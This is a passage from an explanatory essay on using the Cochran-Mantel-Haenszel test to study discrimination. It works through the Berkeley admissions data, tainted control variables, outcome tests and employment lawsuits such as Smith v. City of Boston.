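The best-known data on group differences within strata come from graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. After people alleged bias in the process, Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, two professors and a data analyst at Berkeley, examined the figures in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (1975). There was no lawsuit over these figures, although many later accounts mention one.

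For autumn 1973, the university had 12,763 usable applications to 101 graduate departments. It admitted about 44% of 8,442 men and 35% of 4,321 women, which was 277 fewer women than expected if sex had made no difference (chi-squared = 110.8). Departments made most of the decisions, so the next step was to find the ones responsible. Sixteen could not have a gap because no women had applied or they had rejected nobody. Of the other 85, four admitted significantly fewer women than expected, a total shortfall of 26 women, and six admitted significantly fewer men than expected, a total shortfall of 64 men.

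The shortfall of 277 women had no source because the expected number was wrong. It was based on the assumption that men and women applied to equally selective departments, but the departments that attracted more women tended to be harder to get into. Women made up almost two-thirds of the applicants in English and 2% in mechanical engineering.

Bickel and colleagues then used the CMH test with departments as strata. The expected number of women admitted was 1,432.9, and the departments had admitted 1,493, about 60 more. The statistic was 8.55 (p = 0.003), so the gap was still significant but now favoured women. The calculation covered 96 departments and left out five that had a single applicant each, which makes the N − 1 in Mantel and Haenszel's variance zero. Cochran's version of the variance works for all 101 departments and gave a statistic of 8.61.

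For the four previous years, the same test gave results ranging from 4 fewer women than expected to 25 more, none of them significant. Bickel and colleagues pointed out that gaps in opposite directions could also cancel and produce such low values. They therefore combined the p-values of the separate two-sided tests, which cannot cancel, and got 0.99 for each of the first three years and 0.55 for 1972. Those results make large hidden gaps in opposite directions unlikely, but they don't rule out severe bias in a small department, which would barely change the total.

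### The one department that differs

Most textbooks use a smaller dataset, which comes with R and covers the six largest departments. R Documentation's *Student Admissions at UC Berkeley* reports that 1,198 of 2,691 men (44.5%) and 557 of 1,835 women (30.4%) were admitted. The counts by department appear in the University of Toronto's *Berkeley Graduate Admissions Data*, and the rest of this table is calculated from them.

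| Department | Women applying | Men applying | Women's rate | Men's rate | Odds ratio, women to men | Women admitted minus expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 108 | 825 | 82% | 62% | 2.86 | +19.4 |
| B | 25 | 560 | 68% | 63% | 1.25 | +1.2 |
| C | 593 | 325 | 34% | 37% | 0.88 | −6.0 |
| D | 375 | 417 | 35% | 33% | 1.09 | +3.6 |
| E | 393 | 191 | 24% | 28% | 0.82 | −4.9 |
| F | 341 | 373 | 7% | 6% | 1.21 | +2.0 |

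The six departments admitted 155 fewer women than expected in the combined totals, but 15.4 more when expected numbers are calculated within each department. McGill University's *Combining data from several 2x2 tables* (2000), a set of teaching notes, works through the CMH test by hand. It gets a summed variance of 154.7 and a statistic of 1.52 (p ≈ 0.22). Schwartz (2007), in *Woolf's test, Odds ratio, stratification*, a post to R's mailing list, reports 1.43 with the continuity correction (p = 0.23). Neither result is significant. The common odds ratio puts women's odds of admission at about 1.10 times men's.

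The CMH result is not significant even though one department had a large gap. Department A admitted 82% of women and 62% of men, and its deviation is more than four standard deviations from zero. The CMH test does not detect this gap because department A supplies most of the surplus of admitted women but only 22 of the total variance of 155, while the other five departments add the rest of the variance and a small net shortfall of women. Without department A, the summed deviation is −4.1 and the statistic is 0.12 (p about 0.72).

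Other tests do detect the difference. Woolf's test, an older test of homogeneity that compares the logarithms of the odds ratios, gives a p-value of 0.003 in Schwartz's analysis. In the University of Toronto output, the six separate chi-squared values add up to 19.9 with six degrees of freedom, also p = 0.003. LSE's *Analysis of 3-way contingency tables*, a chapter of course notes, initially leaves out department A. None of the other five departments has a significant gap, although men are still ahead by 36.8% to 27.1% in their combined totals.

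An analyst who searches many strata for the largest gap must account for the number of strata searched. In Bickel and colleagues' full data, the department with the strongest evidence of bias against women had a p-value of 0.00069. If all 85 departments were fair, the probability that at least one would have a p-value that low by chance would be 0.057. Department A's gap remains significant after this kind of adjustment. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with six departments it requires a p-value below 0.0083, and department A's is below 0.0001.

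The test cannot show why department A admitted women at a higher rate, because it uses no information about applicants except sex and department. Bickel and colleagues thought that most departments that favoured women were trying to make up for a long-standing shortage of them, which would fit department A, where 12% of applicants were women. The few women who applied may also have been unusually well qualified. Because the test does not account for qualifications, Bickel and colleagues had to assume that male and female applicants to a given department were equally qualified, and they admitted that this was not true everywhere.

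Schwartz sensibly advises treating a significant homogeneity test as a reason to look more closely at the data. Adding strata until the test is no longer significant defeats that purpose. Whether department should have been held constant at all is a causal question, and Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025) propose a formal test for it in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*.

### Which average the test measures

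The test weights each stratum's rate difference by W × M / N (the number of women times the number of men, divided by the total). Department A has more applicants than department D (933 against 792) but less than half the weight (95 against 197), because few of its applicants were women. Department B has 585 applicants but a weight of only 24.

Other weights give other averages. For the six Berkeley departments, women's average lead in admission rates depends heavily on the choice:

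| Weight given to each department | Women's average lead |
|---|---|
| Number of women applying | 0.1 points |
| CMH weight | 1.8 points |
| Number of applicants | 4.3 points |
| Number of men applying | 7.1 points |

The University of Pennsylvania teaching handout *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* weights the departments' admission rates by number of applicants and gets averages of 43% for women and 39% for men. These averages are all correct. If the departments had admitted women at the men's rates, only two fewer women would have got in, because most women applied to departments where the gap was small or favoured men. If they had admitted men at the women's rates, 191 more men would have got in, 168 of them in department A.

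The CMH weight per applicant is the share of women in the stratum multiplied by the share of men. *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front* (Wei and Niethammer, 2021) uses weights of the same form to measure the fairness of machine-learning models. These "overlap weights" emphasize people who, judging by their other characteristics, could easily belong to either group. The CMH test likewise gives the most weight to openings where both sexes apply in large numbers, which makes statistical sense because those openings contain the most information about how the employer treats comparable women and men. But the test does not measure segregation. If an employer steered every woman into one job and every man into another, no opening would have both women and men to compare.

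Suppose a clinical trial randomly assigns the same fraction of patients in every stratum to the new treatment. The product of the two shares is then the same in every stratum, so each stratum's CMH weight is proportional to its size. Glimm shows that the summed deviation in such a trial is proportional to an unbiased estimate of the average treatment effect, which is how much the overall success rate would change if everyone received the new treatment instead of the old one. This holds even if the treatment works better in some strata than in others.

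A trial can use the CMH test for a weaker null hypothesis, that the average effect is zero even if the treatment helps in some strata and harms in others. Glimm proves that the test has the correct false positive rate for this hypothesis in large samples if the two arms are the same size. The test estimates its variance by pooling both arms, which overstates the variation within strata when effects differ. With equal arms, this overstatement equals the extra variation from the random mix of patients in the sample.

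When the arms differ in size, the test can reject more or less often than its nominal level even if the average effect is zero. In Glimm's most extreme example, four equally common strata have a 30% success rate on the old treatment. The new treatment raises it to 55% in two strata and lowers it to 5% in the other two, so the average effect is zero. A test at the 5% level rejects 5% of the time with equal arms, but about 2.5% of the time if a tenth of patients get the new treatment and 8.7% if nine-tenths do. More realistic simulations, with 100 or 200 patients and milder differences, produced much smaller deviations from the nominal level. Even with twice as many patients in one arm, the one-sided test rejected between 2.3% and 2.6% of the time, close to its nominal 2.5%.

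This interpretation doesn't apply to discrimination data because nobody fixes the share of women in each stratum. Women were 4% of the applicants to department B and 67% in department E. Glimm notes that when shares vary, the summed deviation matches the average across the whole population only if the gap is the same in every stratum.

Two invented job openings, each with 400 applicants, show how much the two averages can differ. The first has 200 women and 200 men and hires 60% of the women and 40% of the men. The second has 40 women and 360 men and hires 40% of the women and 60% of the men. Averaged over all 800 applicants, the gaps of +20 and −20 points cancel. Yet the employer hired 12.8 more women than expected, which is 2.2 standard deviations and significant at the 5% level. Rejecting the hypothesis of no gap in any stratum is correct, but an expert who told a court that this employer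 favoured women on average would be relying on weights the court had probably never considered.

### Significance and size

A statistically significant gap can be small. Bickel and colleagues found a significant result for the whole campus, but the surplus of 60 women was 4% of the expected number, and they called it small.

A large gap can also fail to reach significance when there are few applicants. If the invented employer from the earlier sections had a fifth as many applicants in each group and the same hiring rates, the statistic would be 1.23 and the p-value about 0.27. Women's odds of being hired would still be 62% of men's. A defendant's expert could correctly say that the gap was not significant, but not that the data showed no gap.

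A confidence interval is more informative in both situations. For the six departments, Schwartz's figures imply a 95% confidence interval of 0.94 to 1.30 for the ratio of women's odds to men's. That range includes 1, which is consistent with the non-significant test. It also rules out a large average disadvantage for women within departments, which the p-value alone does not. But the interval assumes the same odds ratio in every department, so it is a poor guide to department A, where the odds ratio was 2.86.

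R Documentation contains an example of the common misreading of an odds ratio as a ratio of chances. It puts the odds ratio in the combined Berkeley totals at 1.83 and interprets it to mean that men were "almost twice as likely to be admitted". In fact, men were about 1.47 times as likely to get in. If p₁ and p₀ are the two groups' selection rates, then

odds ratio = (p₁ / p₀) × (1 − p₀) / (1 − p₁).

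The odds ratio equals the rate ratio multiplied by a factor that is close to 1 when both admission rates are low. Department F admitted 7.0% of women and 5.9% of men, so the rate ratio is 1.19 and the odds ratio is 1.21. In department A, where most applicants got in, the rate ratio is 1.33 and the odds ratio is 2.86. A reader who saw only the odds ratios would greatly overestimate how much women's chances relative to men's differed between these two departments. For all six departments, the Mantel-Haenszel rate ratio from McGill University's notes, inverted to compare women with men, is 1.06.

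## Which factors to hold constant

The CMH test compares people within strata chosen by the analyst, but it cannot be used to judge whether those strata are appropriate. Which comparison is fair depends on how people came to be in different strata and on what the law allows the employer or university to take into account. The choice can reverse the result. In Berkeley's 1973 admissions figures, for example, the totals favoured men, but comparisons within departments favoured women.

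A confounder is the easiest factor to deal with. One of the hypothetical employer's two openings was harder to get than the other, and women and men applied to them in different proportions. If applicants chose freely between the openings, comparing women and men within each one removes a difference that the employer did not cause. But if the employer's recruiters steered women towards one opening, the same comparison also removes some of the discrimination from the result.

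A tainted variable is a control factor that may itself be a product of discrimination. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, quote an example from the legal scholar Ian Ayres about *Griggs*, the case about Duke Power's high-school diploma requirement. An analyst who compared only people with the same schooling would probably have found a smaller racial gap, because the requirement excluded Black workers by excluding people without diplomas. Similarly, lenders who practised redlining refused mortgages to people from minority neighbourhoods, so an analyst who compared only applicants from the same neighbourhood would find no gap.

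The right strata also depend on the legal claim. A Black worker who says the company rejected Black applicants with diplomas but accepted white applicants with diplomas is alleging disparate treatment, so the analyst should hold the diploma constant. A worker who challenges the diploma requirement itself is alleging disparate impact, and should not have to accept the diploma as a control.

The hardest factors to handle depend on both group membership and unrecorded merit. Suppose a company has 100 strong and 100 average candidates of each sex for its senior grade. It admits all the men, but only the 100 strong women and 20 of the average ones. Later it promotes 60% of the strong men and 20% of the average men from that grade, but only 45% of the strong women and 15% of the average women. The promotion rate is 40% for both sexes (80 of 200 men and 48 of 120 women), so a CMH test on the senior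 grade gives a statistic of exactly zero. Yet a woman is only three-quarters as likely to be promoted as an equally able man. The women in the grade are abler on average because the company made it harder for women to get in, and this hides the later discrimination. A test stratified by ability would show 8.3 fewer women promoted than expected, or 2.1 standard deviations.

*A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (2020) simulates a similar problem in criminal justice. Prosecutors use race, criminal history and the arresting officer's report to decide whether to charge someone the police have arrested. Estimates of discrimination that held only criminal history constant were too low in every scenario, while estimates that also held the report constant were accurate. This can happen if officers arrest Black people on weaker evidence, because equal charging rates would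 then mean that prosecutors were harsher on Black suspects. Leaving out a relevant factor can therefore conceal discrimination as well as exaggerate it.

### A biased rating that erases a gap

Supervisor ratings are among the most common controls in employment cases. Suppose a company employs 200 saleswomen and 200 salesmen, and 120 of each meet their sales target. Supervisors give a high rating to every man who met the target but to only half the women who did, and everyone else gets a low rating. The company then promotes half the employees with high ratings and a tenth of those with low ratings, regardless of sex.

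| Stratum | Women promoted | Men promoted | Women promoted minus expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| High rating | 30 of 60 (50%) | 60 of 120 (50%) | 0 |
| Low rating | 14 of 140 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 0 |
| Met sales target | 36 of 120 (30%) | 60 of 120 (50%) | −12 |
| Missed sales target | 8 of 80 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 0 |

Overall, the company promotes 22% of the women and 34% of the men. With ratings as strata, the CMH statistic is zero and the common odds ratio is 1. With sales as strata, the statistic is 7.96 (p = 0.005) and the common odds ratio is 0.51. The test stratified by ratings correctly shows that the promotion committee treated women and men with equal ratings alike. It can't detect the supervisors' bias, because that bias had already determined which stratum each woman was in.

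Now suppose the company kept no sales figures and the ratings were accurate: 120 of the men and only 60 of the women had performed well. The records of ratings and promotions would be the same, but the analysis by rating would now be right. An analyst who left the ratings out would report a shortfall of 12 women that had nothing to do with bias. No statistical test on those records alone can distinguish the two companies. The analyst needs evidence about how the supervisors arrived at their ratings, such as sales figures, though even those could reflect bias if managers gave the men better territories.

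### The 2006 standards on tainted variables

The Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs (OFCCP), the Labor Department agency that enforced an executive order against job discrimination by federal contractors, had to decide who should prove taint. OFCCP's *Interpreting Nondiscrimination Requirements of Executive Order 11246* (2006) set standards for cases of systemic pay discrimination. Because pay is an amount rather than a yes-or-no outcome, the agency used multiple regression, which estimates how pay varies with several factors at once. But the question of which factors to include is the same as for the CMH test.

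OFCCP required its analysts to control for legitimate factors that had influenced pay, such as education, experience, performance and location. They could leave one out only "upon proof that the factor was actually tainted by the employer's discrimination." The agency would investigate taint but not presume it, and it would not accept a smaller pay gap after adding a factor as proof that the factor was tainted. That rule is sound, because the gap shrinks in the same way whether the factor is a biased rating or a fair one.

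Employers argue that leaving out a genuine qualification invents a disparity, and OFCCP cited three appeals court decisions that support them:

- In *Morgan v. United Parcel Service* (2004), Black managers left past pay out of their regression and argued that past pay was itself discriminatory. Their only evidence was the link between race and current pay, which they could show only by leaving past pay out. The court called this "bootstrapping".
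- In *Smith v. Xerox* (1999), the court held that an analysis of layoffs should have included the employees' performance scores, because there was no evidence that the scores were tainted.
- In *Ottaviani v. State University of New York* (1989), women on the faculty at New Paltz argued that academic rank was tainted. The court treated this as a question of fact about that particular college. The women's studies of rank and promotion had not accounted for important factors, and the trial judge found the university's evidence more persuasive.

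The agency also decided not to rely on employers' own categories to determine who was comparable. In the late 1990s, some of its regional offices had assumed that everyone in the same pay grade did similar work. In its 2006 standards, OFCCP rejected this assumption and told investigators to use job descriptions and interviews to find out what people actually did. Civil rights groups had defended pay grades as a useful starting point, and OFCCP kept using them to decide which employers to investigate. Job titles are convenient strata for the CMH test, but they require the same caution. Two people with the same title may do different work, and if an employer gives women a junior title for the same work as men, job title is a tainted variable.

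The rule on proof favours employers where evidence of taint is hard to get. In the sales example, women are half as likely as men to get a high rating, a gap of six standard deviations. Under the reasoning in *Ottaviani*, that gap would not be enough to prove taint, because women might have sold less. Sales figures would show whether they had, but many jobs have no equivalent measure. Presuming taint whenever groups' ratings differ, however, would remove almost every qualification on which groups differ, including honest ones. When the evidence about a factor is weak, analysts can at least report the result with and without that factor, so that a court can see how much it changes the result.

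### How strong a missing factor must be

Employers often respond to a disparity by naming a factor that the analyst left out. By Cornfield's conditions, such a factor can account for a ratio of R between the groups' success rates only if it raises the chance of success at least R-fold and is at least R times as common in the better-off group.

Gastwirth gives a short proof. It starts from the ratio that results when the factor multiplies the chance of success by k, and a share f of the better-off group and a share g of the other group have it:

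R = (1 + f(k − 1)) / (1 + g(k − 1)).

The first condition holds because this fraction cannot exceed k. For the second, multiply both sides by the denominator and rearrange:

R − 1 = (k − 1)(f − Rg).

R and k are both greater than 1, so f − Rg must be positive, and f must be more than R times g.

The last equation also shows how common the factor must be for any given k. At the sales company, the men's promotion rate is 1.55 times the women's. Suppose its lawyers say that the missing factor is a professional certificate that triples the chance of promotion, and that 20% of the women have one. Then 58% of the men would need to have one to account for the whole gap, which is 2.9 times the women's share and well above the minimum of 1.55. If that many men have the certificate, the company should be able to produce evidence of it.

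Gastwirth also describes a case in which the employer's explanation could not account for the disparity. The employer in *Capaci v. Katz & Besthoff* (1983) hired 267 people between 1965 and early 1973, mostly as manager trainees, none of them women. Women made up 16% to 29% of the plausible candidate pools. The employer suggested that fewer women were willing to work nights and weekends, but the court did not believe this. The absence of women among the hires would have been statistically significant even if women had been only 2% of the qualified pool. For the hours to reduce women's share from 16% to 2%, men would have had to be more than nine times as likely as women to accept them. A reduction from 29% would have required a factor of 20.

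Gastwirth criticizes the Supreme Court for accepting the employers' data in *Wards Cove*, the salmon cannery case, without asking how much the alleged flaws in the workers' data could have mattered. Almost every dataset has flaws, so an objection should come with an estimate of how much the flaw could change the result. The conditions, however, apply only to a single yes-or-no factor that explains the entire gap. Several weaker factors might explain it together, and a factor too weak to remove the gap might still reduce it enough to make it non-significant.

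### Strata that are too broad or too narrow

Even with the right factor, the analyst has to decide how finely to divide it, because applicants within a broad band can still differ greatly. Suppose a lender's middle credit band has 300 white and 300 Black applicants. The lender approves 60% of applicants in the upper half of the band and 30% in the lower half, whatever their race. If 200 of the white applicants and 100 of the Black applicants are in the upper half, the lender approves 50% of the white applicants and 40% of the Black applicants. With the whole band as one stratum, the number of Black applicants approved is 15 below the expected number, or 2.5 standard deviations, but this shortfall disappears if each half is its own stratum.

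If strata are too narrow, many will contain only one group and drop out of the test. If 10% of applicants are women and they are spread at random, about 59% of strata with five people will have no women, compared with 12% of strata with 20 people. A stratum in which everyone succeeds or everyone fails also contributes nothing. Matched pairs are the narrowest strata. Breslow and Day point out that pairs in which both people have the same exposure provide no information about its effect. Similarly, a pair of two women or two men contributes nothing to a comparison of women and men.

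These lost strata do not cause false positives in the CMH test, but they waste data and limit the result to people in mixed strata. *Clarifying the Role of the Mantel-Haenszel Risk Difference Estimator* gives a rough guide for clinical trials that weight each stratum by its size. To avoid bias, the number of strata with only one group should be small compared with the square root of the total number of strata, so well below 10 if there are 100 strata. Researchers commonly merge small strata for this reason.

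The number of strata grows quickly as the analyst adds factors. Five factors with four levels each produce 1,024 combinations, more than twice the number of employees at the sales company. The analyst could drop some factors or use broader bands, but either choice may bring back the confounding. The analyst could also replace the strata with a model.

### When logistic regression takes over

Logistic regression estimates how the odds of a yes-or-no outcome depend on several factors at once. For hiring, a simple version is

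log(odds of being hired) = constant for the opening + b × (1 for a woman, 0 for a man) + c × years of experience.

The odds ratio between women and men with the same experience who applied to the same opening is e to the power b. Breslow and Day explain in *Unconditional Logistic Regression for Large Strata*, another chapter of their book on cancer statistics, that the model uses information from neighbouring categories. An applicant with seven years' experience helps to estimate the chances of applicants with six or eight, so the analyst does not need a woman and a man with every combination of characteristics. If none of the factors interact, the five factors that produced 1,024 strata need only 15 coefficients, three for each factor.

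The two methods give the same answer in the simplest case, where the model has only a constant for each opening and a coefficient for sex. A score test measures how steeply the log of the probability of the data changes as the coefficient for sex moves away from zero. That slope is the number of women hired minus the expected number, summed over the openings, which is −13.33 for the invented employer. The test divides the square of the slope by the slope's variance. Day and Byar showed in 1979 that the result is the CMH statistic in conditional logistic regression, which treats the row and column totals as fixed. Ordinary logistic regression estimates a constant for each opening and gives Cochran's variance, so its score statistic for this employer is 6.23 instead of 6.21. Its odds ratio is 0.616, compared with 0.615 from the Mantel-Haenszel formula.

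Ordinary logistic regression gives biased odds ratios when there are many tiny strata, because it estimates a constant for each one from very few people. With one woman and one man per stratum, it estimates a true odds ratio of 2 as about 4. Conditional logistic regression and the CMH test avoid this problem.

With more factors, the methods rely on different assumptions. The CMH test requires no assumption about how the chance of success changes from one stratum to the next, but it counts everyone in a stratum as equally qualified. A logistic model can distinguish between people in the same stratum, but the analyst has to specify how each factor relates to the odds of success. The formula above implies that every extra year of experience multiplies the odds by the same amount. If the employer gives credit for only the first five years, the model's predictions will be wrong for people with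 long careers. If most of those people are men, part of the error may appear in the estimated effect of sex.

The simple model also assumes that each factor has the same effect on pay in every job. OFCCP noted that performance may affect an executive's pay more than a technician's. It required either separate regressions for different kinds of jobs or interaction terms, which let the effect of one factor depend on another. But it kept only the interaction terms that statistical tests supported, because each extra term makes the estimated gap less precise.

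*The Mantel-Haenszel Procedure Revisited* (Fidler and Nagelkerke, 2013) describes a hybrid method that extends the procedure to continuous factors. It replaces the counts in each stratum with probabilities that a statistical model predicts for each person.

The CMH test is usually preferable for a few job openings with plenty of applicants, because a judge can check it by hand and it needs fewer assumptions. Regression is better when several qualifications matter at once, but it doesn't correct for taint. If the analyst controls for the biased ratings in a logistic regression, the gap at the sales company disappears, just as it does in the CMH test.

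### Comparing people with the same risk

When a decision has a clear purpose, such as finding weapons or lending to people who will repay, the analyst can check how well each factor predicts success. Jung and colleagues propose estimating each person's risk from all the available information and then comparing the groups at equal risk. A factor affects the comparison only to the extent that it predicts risk. One version of their method sorts people into bands of estimated risk, which an analyst could also use as strata for a CMH test.

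One study used 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York between 2008 and 2011 to compare frisk rates among people at equal risk of carrying a weapon. Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people, so the odds of being frisked were about 1.7 times as high for Black and Hispanic people as for white people. In an ordinary regression that controlled for everything recorded before the frisk, the odds were only about 1.2 times as high. The gap was substantially larger among people at equal risk of carrying a weapon. The ordinary regression understated it by controlling for the officers' reasons for frisking people, however poorly those reasons predicted weapons.

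A simulation in the same study shows how this can happen. The simulated officers did not consider race directly, and the ordinary regression correctly found no disparate treatment. But the officers relied on characteristics that were more common among Black people and did not predict weapons well enough to justify the extra frisks. As a result, at equal risk, the odds of a frisk were 1.6 times as high for Black people as for white people. The risk-based method estimated this gap correctly.

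The method needs good data on outcomes, but officers find weapons only on people they frisk. The analyst therefore has to assume that people with the same recorded characteristics carry weapons at the same rate whether or not an officer frisks them. Jung and colleagues check how much an unrecorded factor would change the results, using an approach similar to Cornfield's.

### The outcome test

The CMH test is a benchmark test, which compares how often groups receive a decision, usually after adjusting for other factors. The economist Gary Becker proposed comparing the outcomes of those decisions instead. If Black borrowers repay their loans more often than white borrowers, the bank may be lending only to exceptionally safe Black applicants. This outcome test needs no list of control factors, which makes it attractive when the analyst doesn't know what the loan officer knew.

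However, the outcome test can find discrimination where there is none. In an example from Jung and colleagues, white applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying, and Black applicants have either a 99% or a 50% chance. A bank that lends to anyone with at least a 90% chance applies the same standard to everyone, but its Black borrowers repay 99% of the time and its white borrowers 95%. The test would wrongly suggest that the bank had held Black applicants to a higher standard. This problem, called inframarginality, arises because a double standard would affect applicants close to the bank's cut-off, but the repayment rate is an average over all borrowers, most of whom may be far above it.

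*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) combines the two approaches. Its robust outcome test signals discrimination against a group only if the bank approves its members less often and the approved members repay more often. If the bank uses the same cut-off for both groups and one group is generally safer, that group should have both the higher approval rate and the higher repayment rate. A group with a lower approval rate and a higher repayment rate must therefore have faced a higher cut-off.

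The proof assumes that one group is "generally safer" in the sense that its share of applicants always rises as the estimated chance of repayment rises. This assumption can fail if one group's risks are more spread out than the other's. Gaebler and Goel give an example in which a bank uses one cut-off for everyone but approves 50% of one group, of whom 62% repay, and 38% of the other, of whom 67% repay. The robust test would wrongly signal discrimination. They found that the assumption held approximately in data on loans, bar exams, reoffending and police stops, and that the test almost never pointed in the wrong direction in simulations based on these data.

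For police searches, the signs reverse, so the test indicates discrimination if officers search a group more often but find contraband less often. Gaebler and Goel applied it to 2.8 million stops by 56 California law enforcement agencies in 2022. It indicated discrimination against Black people in 33 agencies and against Hispanic people in 32, and was inconclusive for nearly all the others. The ordinary outcome test would have suggested that about a third of the agencies discriminated against white people compared with Black people, which conflicts with most other research on police searches.

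The robust test gives only a yes or an inconclusive result and doesn't measure the size of the gap. It also needs an unbiased record of success. Such a record is plausible for contraband or loan repayments. For hiring, success usually means performance on the job, and the only record may be a supervisor's rating, which could itself be biased.

The robust test still depends partly on the choice of strata. Suppose two groups each have 400 loan applicants, and in each group, half of each branch's applicants have a 90% chance of repaying and half have a 60% chance. A bank's strict branch lends only to the safer half, and its lenient branch lends to everyone. If 300 people in group A apply to the lenient branch and 300 in group B apply to the strict one, with the rest applying to the other branch, the bank approves 87.5% of group A and 62.5% of group B. Their repayment rates are 77% and 84%. The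 robust test on the bank's totals indicates discrimination against group B, even though each branch treated the two groups identically. It no longer does so when run separately for each branch. To decide which analysis is fair, a court would need to know why most of group B applied to the strict branch, and whether the bank had sent them there.

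## Combining exams, years and workplaces in employment lawsuits

A police department may promote a few dozen people from one exam, and a single store may promote three or four people a year. With numbers that small, even a large gap in promotion rates is rarely statistically significant. Plaintiffs therefore want to combine data from different exams, years or workplaces, while employers usually want to analyze each one separately.

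Testing each stratum separately weakens the evidence, even though the employer's decisions are the same. If a shortfall is spread evenly over k strata of the same size and make-up, the number of standard deviations in each stratum is the combined number divided by the square root of k. A shortfall of 4 standard deviations spread evenly over nine such stores is only about 1.3 standard deviations in each store.

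In *Capaci v. Katz & Besthoff* (1983), Gastwirth analysed the data for the EEOC and found that 16% of female applicants and 37% of male applicants had succeeded, a gap that chance would produce less than once in a thousand times. The employer replied that the gap lost much or all of its statistical significance when its own analysis divided the data by year and location. The appeals court found this objection and three others unconvincing.

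The CMH test uses all the data but compares people only within the same exam, year or store. This avoids the risk of Simpson's paradox that comes with simply adding up the totals.

### Gastwirth's proposal

Statisticians were recommending the CMH test for employment lawsuits by 1982, and they advised checking first whether the gap varied between strata. The best-known proposal, *Statistical Methods for Analyzing Claims of Employment Discrimination* (Gastwirth, 1984), argued that lawyers and courts in several recent cases had used weaker tests than their data allowed. It described two ways to combine data, the Mantel-Haenszel procedure and a method based on one-sample binomial tests.

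The Mantel-Haenszel procedure requires data on who applied and who succeeded. One of Gastwirth's datasets, reproduced in lawstat, a package for the statistics program R, as *Hiring Data for Eight Professions and Two Races*, counts the Black and white candidates hired or rejected in eight professions. With professions as strata, the sample output on RDocumentation gives a CMH statistic of 145.84, or about 12 standard deviations.

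The binomial method suits cases where the records show whom an employer hired but not who applied. The analyst multiplies the number of hires by an outside estimate of the group's share of qualified workers to get the expected count, then adds up the deviations and variances across workplaces.

Figures from *Wards Cove*, the salmon cannery case, show both the strength of this method and its main danger. Two of the companies, Bumble Bee and Red Salmon, hired for skilled jobs on the same Alaskan bay. According to Gastwirth's 1992 article, nonwhite workers made up 3 of Bumble Bee's 443 hires and 42 of Red Salmon's 530. The companies' own expert put the nonwhite share of the labour market at 10.1%. At that rate, the two companies together hired 53 fewer nonwhite workers than expected, a shortfall of 5.7 standard deviations. But Bumble Bee accounts for 42 of the 53, and Red Salmon's shortfall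 alone is not significant. A combined test would therefore have made Red Salmon look responsible for a gap that came mostly from Bumble Bee. Gastwirth instead compared the companies with each other, found that the probability of so large a difference arising by chance was less than one in a billion, and concluded that the figures supported a case against Bumble Bee.

It is hard to judge how often courts see the CMH test. *The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel Chi-square Test*, a manual page by Qin, Hui and colleagues for software that Gastwirth co-wrote, calls the procedure "widely used in law cases" but does not list any. Gastwirth's 1992 article describes the courts' usual methods as intuitive comparisons of raw figures and significance measures, such as Fisher's exact test and a count of standard deviations. That year, an appeals court saw a disparity without using a formula when an employer dismissed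 10 of 27 workers over 40 and 1 of 25 younger ones. The test seems better established among the statisticians who testify than in judges' opinions.

The manual page also advises against the continuity correction, on the ground that it tends to overstate the p-value. Breslow and Day recommend the correction, so an expert on either side can cite an authority for the version that helps their case.

### Two exams for Boston police lieutenants

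In *Smith v. City of Boston* (2015), the federal District Court in Massachusetts had to decide whether to combine the results of two promotion exams. Black police sergeants had sued over the multiple-choice exams the city used in 2005 and 2008 to choose lieutenants. The written exam counted for 80% of a candidate's final score, and the department promoted candidates in strict order of score.

| Exam | Minority candidates promoted | White candidates promoted | Minority promotions expected | Deviation | Variance |
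|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 2 of 23 (8.7%) | 25 of 104 (24.0%) | 4.89 | −2.89 | 3.18 |
| 2008 | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 28 of 65 (43.1%) | 9.43 | −4.43 | 4.34 |
| Sum | 7 of 49 | 53 of 169 | 14.32 | −7.32 | 7.52 |

The minority candidates were all Black except for one Hispanic officer in each year. Experts for both sides agreed on the counts, apart from minor discrepancies, and on the use of Fisher's exact test. This test treats the row and column totals of a single two-by-two table as fixed, as the CMH test does for each stratum. It gave a p-value of .052 for promotions from the 2008 exam alone.

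The result depended on two promotions. After the sergeants' expert, Joel Wiesen, wrote a first report, the department promoted one more white sergeant and one more Black sergeant. The CMH formula with the continuity correction gives a p-value of about 0.034 with the earlier counts (4 minority and 27 white promotions) and 0.059 with the later counts.

Wiesen also combined the two exams, explaining that a larger sample makes a more powerful test and shows "the big picture". The city's experts objected that the 2005 and 2008 candidates had not competed for the same jobs, and that combining the exams risked Simpson's paradox and could distort the result even without it. Judge Young refused to combine the exams because they had different questions, average scores and candidates. The sergeants had also failed to take the required administrative steps over the 2005 exam, so they could no longer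 bring a claim over it. The judge asked why, if the 2005 exam could be included, exams from the 1990s or the 1980s could not. Finally, Wiesen seemed to have combined the data only where a single exam gave too weak a result, and he offered no sound reason for doing so except that it helped the side that had hired him.

The opinion contains enough information for a CMH test with each exam as a stratum. The last three columns of the table and the results that follow are calculations from its counts, not figures that the court adopted. The test statistic is

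(−7.32)² / 7.52 = 7.12,

with a p-value of about 0.008. The continuity correction reduces the statistic to 6.18 (p about 0.013). The department promoted 7.3 fewer minority officers than expected, or 2.67 standard deviations. If one promotion had gone to a minority officer instead of a white one, the shortfall would still be 2.3 standard deviations, so the combined result is much less fragile than the result for 2008 alone.

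Minority candidates' odds of promotion were 0.30 times white candidates' odds on the 2005 exam and 0.31 times on the 2008 exam. The common odds ratio across the two exams is 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.13 to 0.73. In terms of probability, a minority candidate was 42% as likely to be promoted as a white candidate who took the same exam.

Adding up the totals would give a weaker statistic of 5.53 (p about 0.019). Minority officers made up 18% of the candidates in 2005 and 29% in 2008, and a larger share of all candidates were promoted after the 2008 exam (36% against 21%), so the totals understate the gap. The city's experts had warned about this distortion, but in the promotion figures it favoured the city.

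### Which of the city's objections stratification answers

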